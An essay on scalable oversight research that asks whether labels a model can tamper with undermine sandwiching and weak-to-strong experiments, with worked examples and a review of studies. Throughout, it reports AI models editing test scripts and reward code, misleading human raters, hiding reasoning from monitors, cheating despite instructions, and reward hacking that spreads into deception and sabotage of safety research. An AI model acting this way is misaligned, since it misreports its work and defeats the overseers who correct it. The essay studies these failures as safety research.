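# Whether Tamperable Supervision Labels Undermine Scalable Oversight Experiments

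## How scalable oversight experiments use labels

Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems on tasks that their supervisors cannot reliably judge unaided. The problem arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people rate a language model's outputs and training makes highly rated behaviour more common and poorly rated behaviour rarer. This works well as long as the raters can tell good output from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), a paper from OpenAI, gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of intricate code. Nobody could read it all and say with confidence whether it does what the user wanted or is safe to run. It is unclear how a model would behave if it were trained on guesses about such things.

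A supervision label is any judgment, measurement or score that people use to train or evaluate a model, such as a rater's thumbs-up, the result of a software test or an entry in an exam's answer key. Research on scalable oversight is mostly about what to do when the available labels are wrong. Researchers need a separate set of correct labels to study this experimentally.

### Sandwiching

The obvious way to test scalable oversight is to try to supervise a superhuman system and see what happens. One reason nobody could run this experiment, according to *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), was that no system at the time broadly exceeded human abilities. That obstacle shrinks as models improve, but a second one remains. A task that no human can judge has no answer key, so an experimenter cannot find out whether the supervision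 worked. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, where they allow themselves correct labels "for scientific and evaluation purposes" but say that truly superhuman tasks would have none.

Sandwiching gets round both obstacles. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues turned it into a research programme. The researchers pick a task on which a model is already more capable than a typical person but less capable than an expert. Non-experts then use the technique under study to try to get the model to do the task reliably, without any help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. Once the non-experts are satisfied, the experts grade the result. Cotra's example was whether people with no medical training, and no access to the medical literature, could get a language model to give only sound medical advice. They would have a capable but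 unreliable helper and no sure way to check it. Everyone would be in roughly the same position with a superhuman system, but in the experiment clinicians can later say where the non-experts went wrong.

The aim is to find techniques that people could apply correctly the first time, without the experts' verdict. Bowman and colleagues tested this set-up with a chat assistant and two sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU, which draws largely on practice exams, and QuALITY, which asks about stories of about 5,000 words that participants could consult for five minutes. People working alone averaged 57% on MMLU and 49% on QuALITY, and the model alone scored at best 66% and 67%. People who could chat with the model averaged 75% and 77%, still below the published estimates of 90% and 93.5% for experts. The participants' averages come from four people per task, after the researchers excluded one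 unusually strong performer from each group, so the experiment mainly shows that suitable tasks exist.

### Three designs

In an Alignment Forum post, Ansh Radhakrishnan describes two broad responses to a weak supervisor: making the supervisor stronger, and making the supervised model generalize better from the labels it gets. Radhakrishnan argues that researchers should treat both as one line of work and score them the same way, by sandwiching with the correct answers held back. Most of the experiments use one of three designs.

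Training on weak labels replaces the non-expert human with a less capable model. Burns and colleagues created this weak supervisor by fine-tuning a small language model (training it further on one task) with correct labels. The supervisor then labelled new examples, making many mistakes, and the researchers fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels. The student might just learn to reproduce the mistakes, but researchers hope it already has a good grasp of the task from its earlier training, so that even poor labels are enough to show it which task to do. When the student ends up more accurate than the labels it learned from, researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization. Burns and colleagues found it in nearly all their settings, though to very different degrees. The design is popular partly because it needs no human participants and works with any pair of models,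 so researchers can try many ideas quickly.

Some researchers try to avoid bad labels by training on easy problems. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) note in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* that labels for hard questions are expensive and often wrong; even people with or working towards a PhD can err as much as 40% of the time on some specialized physics problems. The researchers therefore trained models only on questions that people can label correctly and tested them on harder ones. For American school science, "easy" meant grades 3 to 5 and "hard" meant grade 8. For mathematical word problems, they measured difficulty by the number of steps in the solution. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) describes a less direct method, in which researchers train an evaluator on easy problems and then use it to supervise another model on hard ones. Both methods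 assume that labels for easy problems are accurate.

Giving a judge help from AI is meant to produce a better label from the start. The best-known version is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge, human or machine, picks one. (*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes this from "debates" in which several models discuss a question and take a majority vote.) In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. They assigned the two statements in each pair to two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, and gave each copy three turns of at most 100 words. The judge chose a statement and rated their confidence before seeing the debate, then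 did both again afterwards. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while the results for weaker AI judges were mixed.

### The three jobs of a label

Labels have three uses in these designs. A label is a *training signal* when it changes the model under study. It is a *trusted reference* when the experimenters treat it as reliable and let the method use it, for instance to train the weak supervisor. It contributes to the *final score* when the experimenters use it only to grade the outcome. The method should never have had access to labels of this last kind, which are called held-out labels.

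| Design | Training signal | Trusted reference | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on weak labels | The weak supervisor's answers | Correct labels used to train the supervisor | Correct labels on test cases |
| Training on easy labels | Labels on easy cases | The same labels | Correct labels on hard cases |
| Helping a judge by debate | The judge's verdicts, if training follows | Often none | The answer the researchers know to be true |

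Carro and colleagues did not train any models, so they used the judge's verdict only as the outcome to grade. In other debate experiments, the verdict is used as a training reward, so a judge's mistake affects the next version of the model.

Researchers need some discipline to keep labels meant for scoring from influencing the rest of an experiment. Bowman and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after each question so that they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. They acknowledge that this departs from sandwiching, because nobody supervising a superhuman system would get such feedback. It seems to have made little difference, since accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against the correct labels many times during development, so they held out their largest model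 and about half of their language tasks until late in the process. They also found that student models did better if training stopped when accuracy on the correct labels peaked. They rightly call this cheating, because labels meant for scoring would then influence the training.

### Performance gap recovered

A bare accuracy figure says little about how well a student coped with bad labels. A score of 72% might be a triumph for one model and a disappointment for another. Burns and colleagues therefore measured the student against two other results: the accuracy of its weak supervisor, and the accuracy that the same large model reaches when it trains on correct labels, which they call the strong ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between the two that the student covers. As a fraction, the form it takes in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025),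 it is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student accuracy} - \text{weak supervisor accuracy}}{\text{strong ceiling accuracy} - \text{weak supervisor accuracy}}$$

Suppose the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72%, and a student trained on correct labels 80%. The student has gained 12 points out of a possible 20, so PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student did only as well as its supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as the student trained on correct labels. PGR is negative if the student does worse than its supervisor.

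PGR is more sensitive to noise when the gap is small. In the example, one point of student accuracy changes PGR by 0.05. If the ceiling were 62% instead of 80%, one point would change it by 0.5, and ordinary noise could make a failure look like a success. The baseline also matters. Hase and colleagues use a similar ratio, but their baseline is the large model's performance before any training on the task, because in their experiments this was often better than a trained weak model's performance. If the student in the example had scored 70% before training, its final score of 72% would be a gain of 2 points out of a possible 10, giving a ratio of 0.2 instead of 0.6.

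Researchers still use PGR. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), copies of the company's model Claude searched for training methods that would raise PGR, with a weak model standing in for human supervisors. But experimenters can calculate PGR only when the correct answers are known, because they need held-out labels to measure all three accuracies and correct training labels to find the ceiling.

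### What if the label itself is open to interference?

Supervisors in these experiments make mistakes because the researchers deliberately limit their knowledge or time. The supervisor may be a small model, a layperson assessing specialist claims, or a reader with five minutes for a long story. In some debate experiments, the judge cannot see the text under discussion. These supervisors should make fewer errors if they are given more knowledge or an easier question.

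Researchers know that this is a simplification. Burns and colleagues warn that weak models may make different kinds of mistakes from the ones humans will make. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* describes the most challenging case as one where labels contain systematic errors that a model is clever enough to exploit, and compares it to a student who learns to write answers that a less intelligent teacher will mark highly. In that comparison the teacher still decides the marks, but a label can also be wrong because the model gained access to the stored labels and changed them.

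In software, for example, a programmer might ask an AI agent to fix a program and use automatic tests to check whether the fix works. The test result is the label. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) presents a benchmark that puts a programming problem, a solution file, a file of test cases and the script that runs the tests in one folder, and lets coding agents edit all of it. An agent can write a correct program, but it can also change the script so that the tests pass whatever the program does, which gives a broken program the label "pass". This can happen even when the program is easy to check, and anyone who ran the original tests would see the failure at once. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists this behaviour among the ways coding agents cheat and calls it "evaluation-harness tampering".

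Tampering generally means interfering with the process that produces a label so that the label comes out favourable even though the thing it should record never happened. It was rare in the EvilGenie benchmark. Gabor and colleagues gave three commercial agents 145 well-specified problems and found one edited test script, apart from a few deletions that looked like tidying up. The program in that case was correct anyway, so the label was true despite the interference. A low rate on one benchmark does not settle how often tampering happens elsewhere, particularly when agents train against tests they can access.

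Radhakrishnan reserves plain sandwiching for models that are not trying to confound their overseers, and proposes a separate, adversarial test for models that are. But a model with write access and a reward for passing can edit a test script with little plotting. If the labels that people use to oversee real systems can be tampered with in the same way, on easy cases as well as hard ones, it is unclear how much anyone can conclude from experiments whose supervisors err only because they know too little.

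## How tampering errors differ from difficulty errors

A label can be wrong because the case was too hard, as when a supervisor misreads a difficult question, or because of tampering, as when a model rewrites a test script. We call the first a difficulty error and the second a tampering error, though neither term is standard. An experiment that only counts wrong labels treats the two alike, and some notation helps to show when that is a mistake.

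In January 2025 Anthropic used R for the signal that developers have, such as the verdicts of fallible annotators, and R* for the correct signal, which they cannot get. If each is 1 for success and 0 for failure, then R − R* is 0 when the label is right, 1 when the supervisor accepts a failure, and −1 when the supervisor rejects a success. Training rewards the model for a high R, regardless of R*. A model that can predict R − R* can therefore identify the failures that the supervisor will accept, and Anthropic is concerned that training will push it towards producing them.

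Random errors offer nothing to predict. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of errors in the automatic checkers that score language models during reinforcement learning. If a checker's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, they note, the average label is

$$E[R \mid R^*] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,R^*$$

where ρ⁺ is the share of wrong answers that the checker passes and ρ⁻ is the share of correct answers that it rejects. With both at 10%, a correct answer earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.1. The labels are noisy, but the model still does best by being right, and this holds as long as the two error rates add up to less than 1. Human judgments can be noisy in the same way. The Alignment Forum post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats this as a matter of asking often enough, and systematic human error as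 a separate problem.

Errors are systematic when they follow a pattern a capable model can learn. Some wrong answers might then earn 1 every time, which is more than the 0.9 a correct answer earns. Difficulty errors can be systematic too. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting what people will think and say, and such a model could predict many honest human mistakes. So R − R* does not by itself distinguish tampering errors from difficulty errors.

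### Four differences

Tampering, as defined here, always turns a failure into a pass, so its errors favour the model. A supervisor confused by a difficult task accepts some bad work but also rejects some good work. The direction of the errors matters a good deal. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a perfect checker that they had corrupted on purpose. In one run the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. A model from the Qwen family learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then improved much as usual, but later. In another run the checker passed anything containing the word "python". The model learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number, and according to Gupta and Joshi its accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with an uncorrupted checker.

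Honest errors can also fall mostly in one direction, so a lopsided error rate is poor evidence of tampering on its own. On one set of mathematics problems in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a language model checker passed 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, while a rule-based checker passed no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones.

Tampering errors can also occur in easy cases. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, studies "measurement tampering", in which a model subverts several measurements of the same outcome. A follow-up post, *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, adds the condition that the measurements would have been good enough without interference. Its examples are replacing a camera feed with made-up footage,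 disabling tests and threatening annotators.

A guard watching a diamond through a camera could be fooled in two ways. The guard might be unable to tell diamond from glass, which is a difficulty error that a course in gemmology would help with but a better lock on the camera would not. Or someone might have replaced the footage, which is a tampering error that calls for the lock instead. Many scalable oversight techniques give the supervisor more knowledge, time or assistance, as the course does. They may do nothing for a guard who already knows what a diamond looks like but is watching a recording.

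A third difference is that one act of tampering can corrupt several checks at once. Suppose three checks each err 10% of the time, independently. A majority vote among them errs only 2.8% of the time, and all three err together in one case in a thousand. These figures no longer hold if all three checks read from a file that the model can edit. Anthropic similarly worries that when one AI system monitors another, the monitor's failures may cluster in the episodes where the monitored system misbehaves, because that system has subverted the monitor or is colluding with it.

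This difference is also one of degree, because honest checks are often less independent than they look. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading AI judges provided about as much information as two independent votes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper about handing AI safety research to AI agents, suggests that shared weights, data and training may make AI outputs more correlated than their human equivalents. Three copies of one model might all accept the same bad argument even without tampering.

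Finally, training can increase the number of tampering errors, because the model's own behaviour produces them. Training a model on whatever earned a good label can make it tamper more often, and then a larger share of the labels is wrong. Difficulty errors don't grow this way when the set of questions is fixed, because training adds no hard questions to it.

### Three sets of labels with the same accuracy

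In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, 500 are truly positive. The labels are 80% accurate, so 200 are wrong. A student trains on these labels, and researchers test it on new cases from the same mixture. If the same student would reach 100% with correct labels, PGR is its test accuracy minus 80%, divided by 20 points.

In the first version, the supervisor labels 600 easy cases correctly and flips a coin for 400 hard ones, getting half of those right. The coin flips contain no pattern, so the student can learn the true rule only from the easy cases and must then apply it to the hard ones. A student that fits the simplest rule to the labels may do this, and at best its accuracy approaches 100%, which gives a PGR of 1. If the student can recognize hard cases and learns to guess on them, its accuracy stays at 80%.

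In the second version, 200 of the 500 negative cases carry a visible trace of tampering, such as an edited line in a test script, and all 200 are labeled positive. The other 800 labels are correct. A student that fits these labels learns to answer "positive" when the case is truly positive or shows the trace. This rule matches every label, so the student is right 80% of the time, the same as the labels, and PGR is 0.

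In the third version, the supervisor makes 200 mistakes on hard cases without any tampering, but the mistakes follow a pattern, for instance because a common misconception always leads to the same wrong answer. A student that can learn the misconception will also fit the labels perfectly, so PGR is again 0.

| Source of the 200 errors | Label accuracy | Student accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips on 400 hard cases | 80% | up to 100% | up to 1 |
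| Tampering that leaves a visible trace | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Honest mistakes that follow a learnable pattern | 80% | 80% | 0 |

In fixed data, then, whether the student can predict the errors matters more than what caused them. Burns and colleagues found much the same in a simplified experiment on science questions. They built weak supervisors that saw only some of the features available to the student, which guaranteed that the student could reproduce every mistake. The student reproduced most of them and barely improved on its supervisor. When they instead made equally accurate labels by flipping correct ones at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. These flips were spread across all kinds of cases, so the correct label was more common even on hard ones. The coin flips in the example help the student less. When the researchers added random flips to the learnable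 mistakes, the student learned to ignore the flips but still reproduced the mistakes.

They also flipped the labels of the longest questions. Length has nothing to do with the right answer but is easy to detect, which makes it a reasonable stand-in for a trace of tampering. Students learned these errors much faster than the errors of a real weak model.

The cause of the errors still matters when repairing the data. Developers who recognize an edited test script as a sign of tampering can throw out the 200 tampered cases and keep the 800 correct labels. Labels that are wrong because of a misconception the developers share are harder to fix, since the developers have no reason to suspect them. But the student that learned from the tampered labels would be dangerous to use as a judge of other models, because it would give full marks for tampering.

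### When the model produces the cases

The model can also produce its own training data. In each round, it attempts a task many times, the developers keep the attempts with a positive label, and the model trains until its behaviour matches the mixture they kept.

Honest attempts succeed 40% of the time, and their labels are right 90% of the time. So 36% of honest attempts succeed and pass, and 6% fail but pass anyway, for a total pass rate of 42%. Attempts that tamper with the label never succeed but always pass. At the start, 1% of attempts tamper.

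Each round keeps every tampering attempt and only 42% of the honest ones, so the ratio of tampering to honest attempts grows by a factor of 1/0.42, or about 2.4. After n rounds it is

$$\frac{0.01}{0.99} \times \left(\frac{1}{0.42}\right)^{n}$$

| Rounds | Attempts that tamper | Attempts labelled positive | Attempts that succeed | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 43% | 40% | 89% |
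| 5 | 44% | 67% | 23% | 51% |
| 10 | 98% | 99% | 0.7% | 1.5% |

The developers see only the column of positive labels, which looks like success. An audit before training would also have reassured them, because 89% of the labels were correct then and almost all the errors were honest mistakes.

Those honest errors make up the same share of honest passes in the tenth round as in the first, because failed honest attempts pass only by luck, which a model cannot learn. Real training can tolerate many errors of this sort, though the tolerance varies. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still improved from about 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with clean rewards. A model from the Llama family collapsed with only 30% reversed.

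A systematic difficulty error would spread just as tampering does. If the labeller always passed wrong answers that cited a certain textbook, citing the textbook would become more common by the same factor of 2.4. Egashira and colleagues saw something like this when they let their checker accept sums that were close to the right answer. By about the fiftieth step, nearly every wrong answer passed and accuracy stopped improving. Their results also suggest that the initial error rate is a poor guide to how training will end. When they narrowed the range of accepted wrong answers to one side of the correct one, the checker made fewer errors at the start, but the models ended up worse, apparently because they had learned to give answers that were too high or too low.

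In the example, the spread of tampering depends on how often it passes compared with honest work. Tampering that worked only 30% of the time would die out, because honest attempts pass more often. At 50% it would grow slowly, to about 5% of attempts after ten rounds. If honest attempts solved the task 95% of the time, they would pass the check 86% of the time, and even tampering that always worked would reach only about 4% after ten rounds. Tampering therefore spreads faster when the honest task is harder. Gupta and Joshi report the same tendency in experiments where models could overwrite their own checker, which they learned to do most readily when legitimate reward was scarce.

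The example holds honest skill fixed, which makes it more pessimistic than some real training runs. The models that Egashira and colleagues trained started at about 20% accuracy and could reach 90%. The researchers tested a range of short phrases that the checker always passed, mostly ones that appeared in 5% to 15% of outputs before training. Among the rarer phrases, those that tended to accompany wrong answers became rarer still, even though the checker rewarded them every time. Learning to solve the problems evidently increased the reward more than learning the phrase did. A small amount of tampering can therefore disappear without intervention, but it would be rash to count on this when the task is hard and honest progress is slow. These experiments also used small models and mostly mathematics tasks. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from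 the Qwen family.

### Boundary cases

Editing a test script is clearly tampering, while an honest misreading of a proof is clearly a difficulty error. For cases in between, a rough test is whether the supervisor would have labelled the same outcome correctly without the interference. The original tests would have failed the broken program, so the edited script produced a tampering error.

By this test, flattery is fairly clearly tampering. If a rater gives a mediocre essay a high mark but would have given it a lower one without the accompanying compliment, the compliment interfered with the label. A misleading explanation is harder to classify, because without it the rater may have no idea whether the work is good, which makes the error one of difficulty as well. A good explanation also changes the rater's verdict, which is what the developers want.

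One commenter on *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* argues that this blurs a distinction that matters for training, between manipulating a user who rates the answers and directly overwriting a reward. Many small adjustments can lead from helping a user to manipulating them, but the commenter does not expect a model to start overwriting its reward if its early training rewarded it for the right thing. Penalizing answers that look manipulative may only produce manipulation that is harder to spot. Replying to a different comment, a defender of the approach concedes that some behaviour falls in a grey area, but expects that raters with enough budget to analyse many measurements would still give rewards that are not catastrophic. That seems plausible for a factory's output but much less so for an essay, where the rater's opinion may be the only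 measurement available.

Weak tests raise a different problem. A program can pass because the tests never try the input that would break it. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well in ways the designers did not intend, but it is not tampering, because the tests ran exactly as written. Gupta and Joshi report that for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of software problems, an automated attacker found an incorrect fix that passed the tests. They list flaws in the checker and access that lets a model alter the checker or the surrounding environment as separate sources of error.

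The consequences do not always follow this distinction. In another study from the survey, weak tests inflated the training reward, but the inflation did not grow over 800 steps and did no measurable harm to accuracy on better tests. By contrast, some of the AI judges that Gupta and Joshi describe will approve an answer consisting of a single colon. This is also a weak check, since nobody has altered the judge. But any person can see that a colon does not answer the question, the same trick works on several judges, and this kind of error can spread rapidly in training. With one such judge, 94% of a model's outputs turned into the phrase "Thought Process:". For the outcome of a training run, this error is probably as worrying as an edited file.

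Tampering may also be hard to notice. Anyone who opens the file can see that a test was deleted, but a model could instead change some distant piece of software on which the test depends. An intact test would still make it easy to check whether the program works, but it would be hard to tell whether the test is intact. The Redwood researchers worry most about this situation, where people cannot follow what the model did and so cannot tell that it tampered. Ordinary scalable oversight research is still relevant here, because a technique that helps people judge complicated work might also help them judge whether that work has disturbed the measurements.

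### Is there a sharp definition?

An obvious objection is that nobody has defined measurement tampering precisely. The post on measurement tampering calls the properties it relies on "somewhat fuzzy" and reports finding no definition that settles whether a given dataset has the right structure. Roger and colleagues treat measurement tampering as one type of specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the letter of its instructions but defeats their purpose. But whether an action games an instruction or violates it depends on the wording. Editing the tests satisfies the instruction "make the tests pass" but violates "make these tests pass, as written".

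Another commenter on the post thinks the distinction between making things better and making the supervisor err is a value judgment, and expects language models to make it moderately well. The reply is that this may fail where people do not understand the work at all, as with a future model that designs useful proteins by methods nobody can follow.

The objection does little to weaken the worked examples. Their arithmetic depends on whether the student can predict the errors, whether the errors favour the model, and whether the model can produce more of them, not on whether the errors count as "tampering". An experimenter can measure all three properties when R* is available. The objection is more serious for the claim that tampering is an easier problem than label error in general. That claim assumes tampering has a distinctive structure that a detection method can use, and without a definition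 it is hard to say in advance which real cases will have that structure.

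## Evidence that models tamper with their training signals

The worked examples assumed that a model tampers at least occasionally and that tampering is rewarded. Whether real models do this in training is surprisingly hard to test. Researchers need a label that the model can interfere with and a second check that it cannot influence. They also need to know how much help the model had in finding the exploit, because a model that someone taught to cheat is weak evidence of what ordinary training produces.

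### Two studies from 2024

Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, tested whether a model that learns mild forms of gaming will go on to worse ones. They trained an Anthropic model on a series of tasks with deliberately flawed rewards, starting with flattery and ending with altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. They then gave it a new task in which it could edit the code that calculated its reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%), while a model that had not trained on the series never did so in 100,000 trials. The trained model had therefore learned something more general than the specific tricks it was rewarded for.

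Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, point out that Denison's team designed its rewards to be hacked. Wen's team tested whether a model would learn to mislead people under ordinary training. They used RLHF on a small Llama model that answered questions about long passages and argued for each answer, with rewards from a second model that imitated human judgments. Afterwards, 35 paid evaluators had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right, and the researchers compared their verdicts with those of readers who had no time limit.

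Training raised evaluators' approval of the answers by 6 to 9 percentage points, depending on the reward model, but accuracy barely improved. With a reward model built for this task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. On programming problems, computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program, and the share of incorrect programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

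The 41% error rate reflects difficulty, since evaluators had only three minutes to check a passage of about 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues calculated the rates before and after training on questions that the model got wrong both times. Each question had only two possible answers, so the model was defending the same wrong answer and only its argument had changed. Many evaluators who accepted the new argument would presumably have rejected the old one, which is a fairly good reason to call the 24-point increase tampering. But the increase also partly reflects difficulty, because these evaluators would have done better with more time, which would not help someone reading the results of an edited test.

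One weakness of the programming result is that the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. Still, this reward agreed with the evaluators' judgments nearly as well as the evaluators agreed with one another. The trained model's faulty programs also passed tests that the students wrote during the study, which the model could not have seen. When the researchers trained on correct labels instead, accuracy improved and the model misled people far less often, so the problem was the reward, not RLHF itself.

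Rising scores with flat accuracy do not by themselves prove tampering. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an AI grader marked answers to medical and science questions against a list of criteria. With a weaker grader, the reward rose sharply, while ratings from a panel of reference graders improved much less and then levelled off. A better grader narrowed the gap but did not close it. The models had learned what an imperfect grader would reward, without anyone tampering with either grader, yet the resulting graph looks much like one from a run in which the model edits its own tests.

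### Coding agents in ordinary training

Coding supplies the clearest cases because the model can often edit the files used to grade it. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker et al., 2025) studied OpenAI models that write out their reasoning before they act. According to the summary in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026), o3-mini had access to both the program and its tests, and at first it learned overt exploits such as rewriting the scripts that graded it. Nobody had trained or prompted it to do this. The exploits were revealed by its written reasoning, where it openly discussed making a check succeed regardless of the program.

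A second model can monitor a model's reasoning for signs of cheating, and developers might be tempted to subtract points whenever it flags some. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, this can teach the model to hide its reasoning and keep cheating. The monitor's verdict is an accurate check while it is kept out of training, but once it counts towards the reward, it becomes another label that the model can manipulate.

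*The Verification Horizon*, from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives the most detailed count from a developer's own training. After closing some known loopholes, the team used an automated reviewer to check a model's attempts at software tasks for behaviour that might earn a pass illegitimately.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
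| Tampering with the system that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Tampering was therefore fairly common, but attempts that involved it passed less often than average. This doesn't show that training was discouraging tampering, because a model may tamper mainly when it is stuck, in which case the low pass rate reflects hard tasks. The team would need to compare tampering and honest attempts at the same task to find out whether tampering made an attempt more likely to pass.

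Retrieving an existing solution earned the most reward, but it is not tampering in the sense used here. The tests run as written and the program works. The label misleads only if it is read as evidence that the model can solve the problem itself. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes the same behaviour in early training runs, in which models found fixes in a project's history or copied working code from elsewhere in the environment. Its developers removed the copies and the revealing history. To address tampering, they also isolated and restored the test files so that a model's edits could not affect its final score. Much of what people report as reward hacking in coding is this kind of copying, so a rate that combines copying with tampering overstates how often the labels themselves are false.

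The same caution applies to the Qwen team's comparison of ordinary training with training that penalized a list of suspicious behaviours, mostly ways of looking up the answer. With the penalty, the average share of attempts on three sets of software problems that passed and triggered the monitor fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, while the share that passed without triggering it rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The total pass rate was 68.8% without the penalty and 61.1% with it, so a developer who looked only at the tests would have wrongly chosen the model trained without the penalty.

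However, the same monitor both supplied the penalty and judged whether attempts were clean, so a model that had learned to avoid only the shortcuts on its list would also look clean. The team reduced this problem by having an AI reviewer search new attempts for shortcuts missing from the list, but it had no independent answer key.

### How much help did the models have?

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, in which MacDiarmid and colleagues told a model about certain exploits, either in its prompt or by first training it on documents that described them. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production environments that were vulnerable to those exploits. The model learned to use them and, as Rogero recounts, also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage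 safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks.

The researchers gave the model knowledge of the exploits, and it learned to use them during training. This setup is less artificial than it might sound, since future models' training data will probably describe reward hacking anyway. But the experiment does not show whether a model would have found these exploits by itself, and outsiders could not check the result on Anthropic's models.

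Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated Anthropic's experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They left three exploits available in a set of programming tasks. In one version, the prompt described the exploits and asked the model not to use them. All four models learned to use them anyway under most training settings. In another version, the models knew of the exploits only from documents. Two models from the Olmo family learned to cheat in both of their runs, but two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family never did. The wider misbehaviour that Anthropic had found appeared inconsistently across runs, so that part of its result looks fragile. The finding that models learn the exploits seems to carry over to other models fairly well.

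Asking a model not to cheat evidently does little to stop it when cheating earns the reward. Rogero reproduces a 2025 table from METR, an organization that evaluates frontier models, that shows an 80% rate of reward hacking both with and without a plain request not to cheat. Those figures come from tests of finished models, but stronger wording during training can have an effect. When Khalifa and colleagues added instructions against changing the tests, cheating fell below 20%, but the model also got worse at the task, and its real success rate dropped to zero with the strictest wording.

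Their experiment is otherwise the cleanest measurement of tampering in training, because the correct label is exact and easy to compute. The model has to combine some given numbers to reach a target. One file states the problem and another tests the solution, and the model can edit both. It receives its reward when the test passes. A separate check, which the model never sees, tests its answer against the original problem. Cheating means passing the test but failing the separate check, or $R = 1$ and $R^* = 0$ in the notation of the previous section.

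Only two of eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. One, a small Qwen model, ended up cheating about 60% of the time by changing the problem into one it could solve. The other six models got better at the puzzle, even though they could have cheated throughout.

The results changed when the models first trained on examples from a stronger model. Khalifa and colleagues collected 16,000 attempts from OpenAI's o4-mini and, following common practice, kept only the 15,599 that passed the test. Of these, 1.2% were cheating attempts, because o4-mini had sometimes cheated without being asked when it could not find a solution. This small share was enough to make a larger Qwen model that had previously behaved well cheat in over 96% of cases by the end of reinforcement learning, and its real success rate collapsed. Several other models also learned to cheat, to varying degrees,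 though one Llama model's cheating rate stayed near zero.

In this experiment, the tamperable label first let cheating examples through the filter and later rewarded the model for copying them. When the researchers used the correct label to remove those examples, cheating stayed near zero throughout the later training, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, more than under any other remedy they tried. An audit of the original examples would have found nearly 99% of them correct.

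### Learning what the grader wants

A model that edits one kind of test may have learned only that behavior. It would be more worrying if training taught models to look for whatever the grader rewards, because they could then do the same with labels they had never encountered. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, tests whether training has this effect.

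The experiment used two copies of a version of OpenAI's o3 model. One copy trained on invented documents saying that graders reward one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style. The other copy trained on documents with the preferences swapped. If the model follows only the leadership's preferences, each copy should write in the style its documents say the leadership prefers. If it follows the graders' preferences, each copy should write in the other style. Comparing the two copies shows whose preferences the model follows and cancels out any general tendency toward one style.

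The researchers repeated this with versions of o3 from several points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. The late version's honesty also depended much more on what it thought the grader rewarded, including in a test where it had promised not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a model that Redwood Research had deliberately trained to reward hack. On one of the coding styles, that model's measured preference for the grader's side was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

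None of this is tampering, since a model can care a great deal about its grader and still earn its scores honestly. A model can also edit tests out of habit, without any notion of a grader. The o3 result comes from one run, without the safety training that a released model would receive. But it counts against the idea that tampering is always an isolated trick, which matters if developers hope to prevent tampering by removing the tricks one by one.

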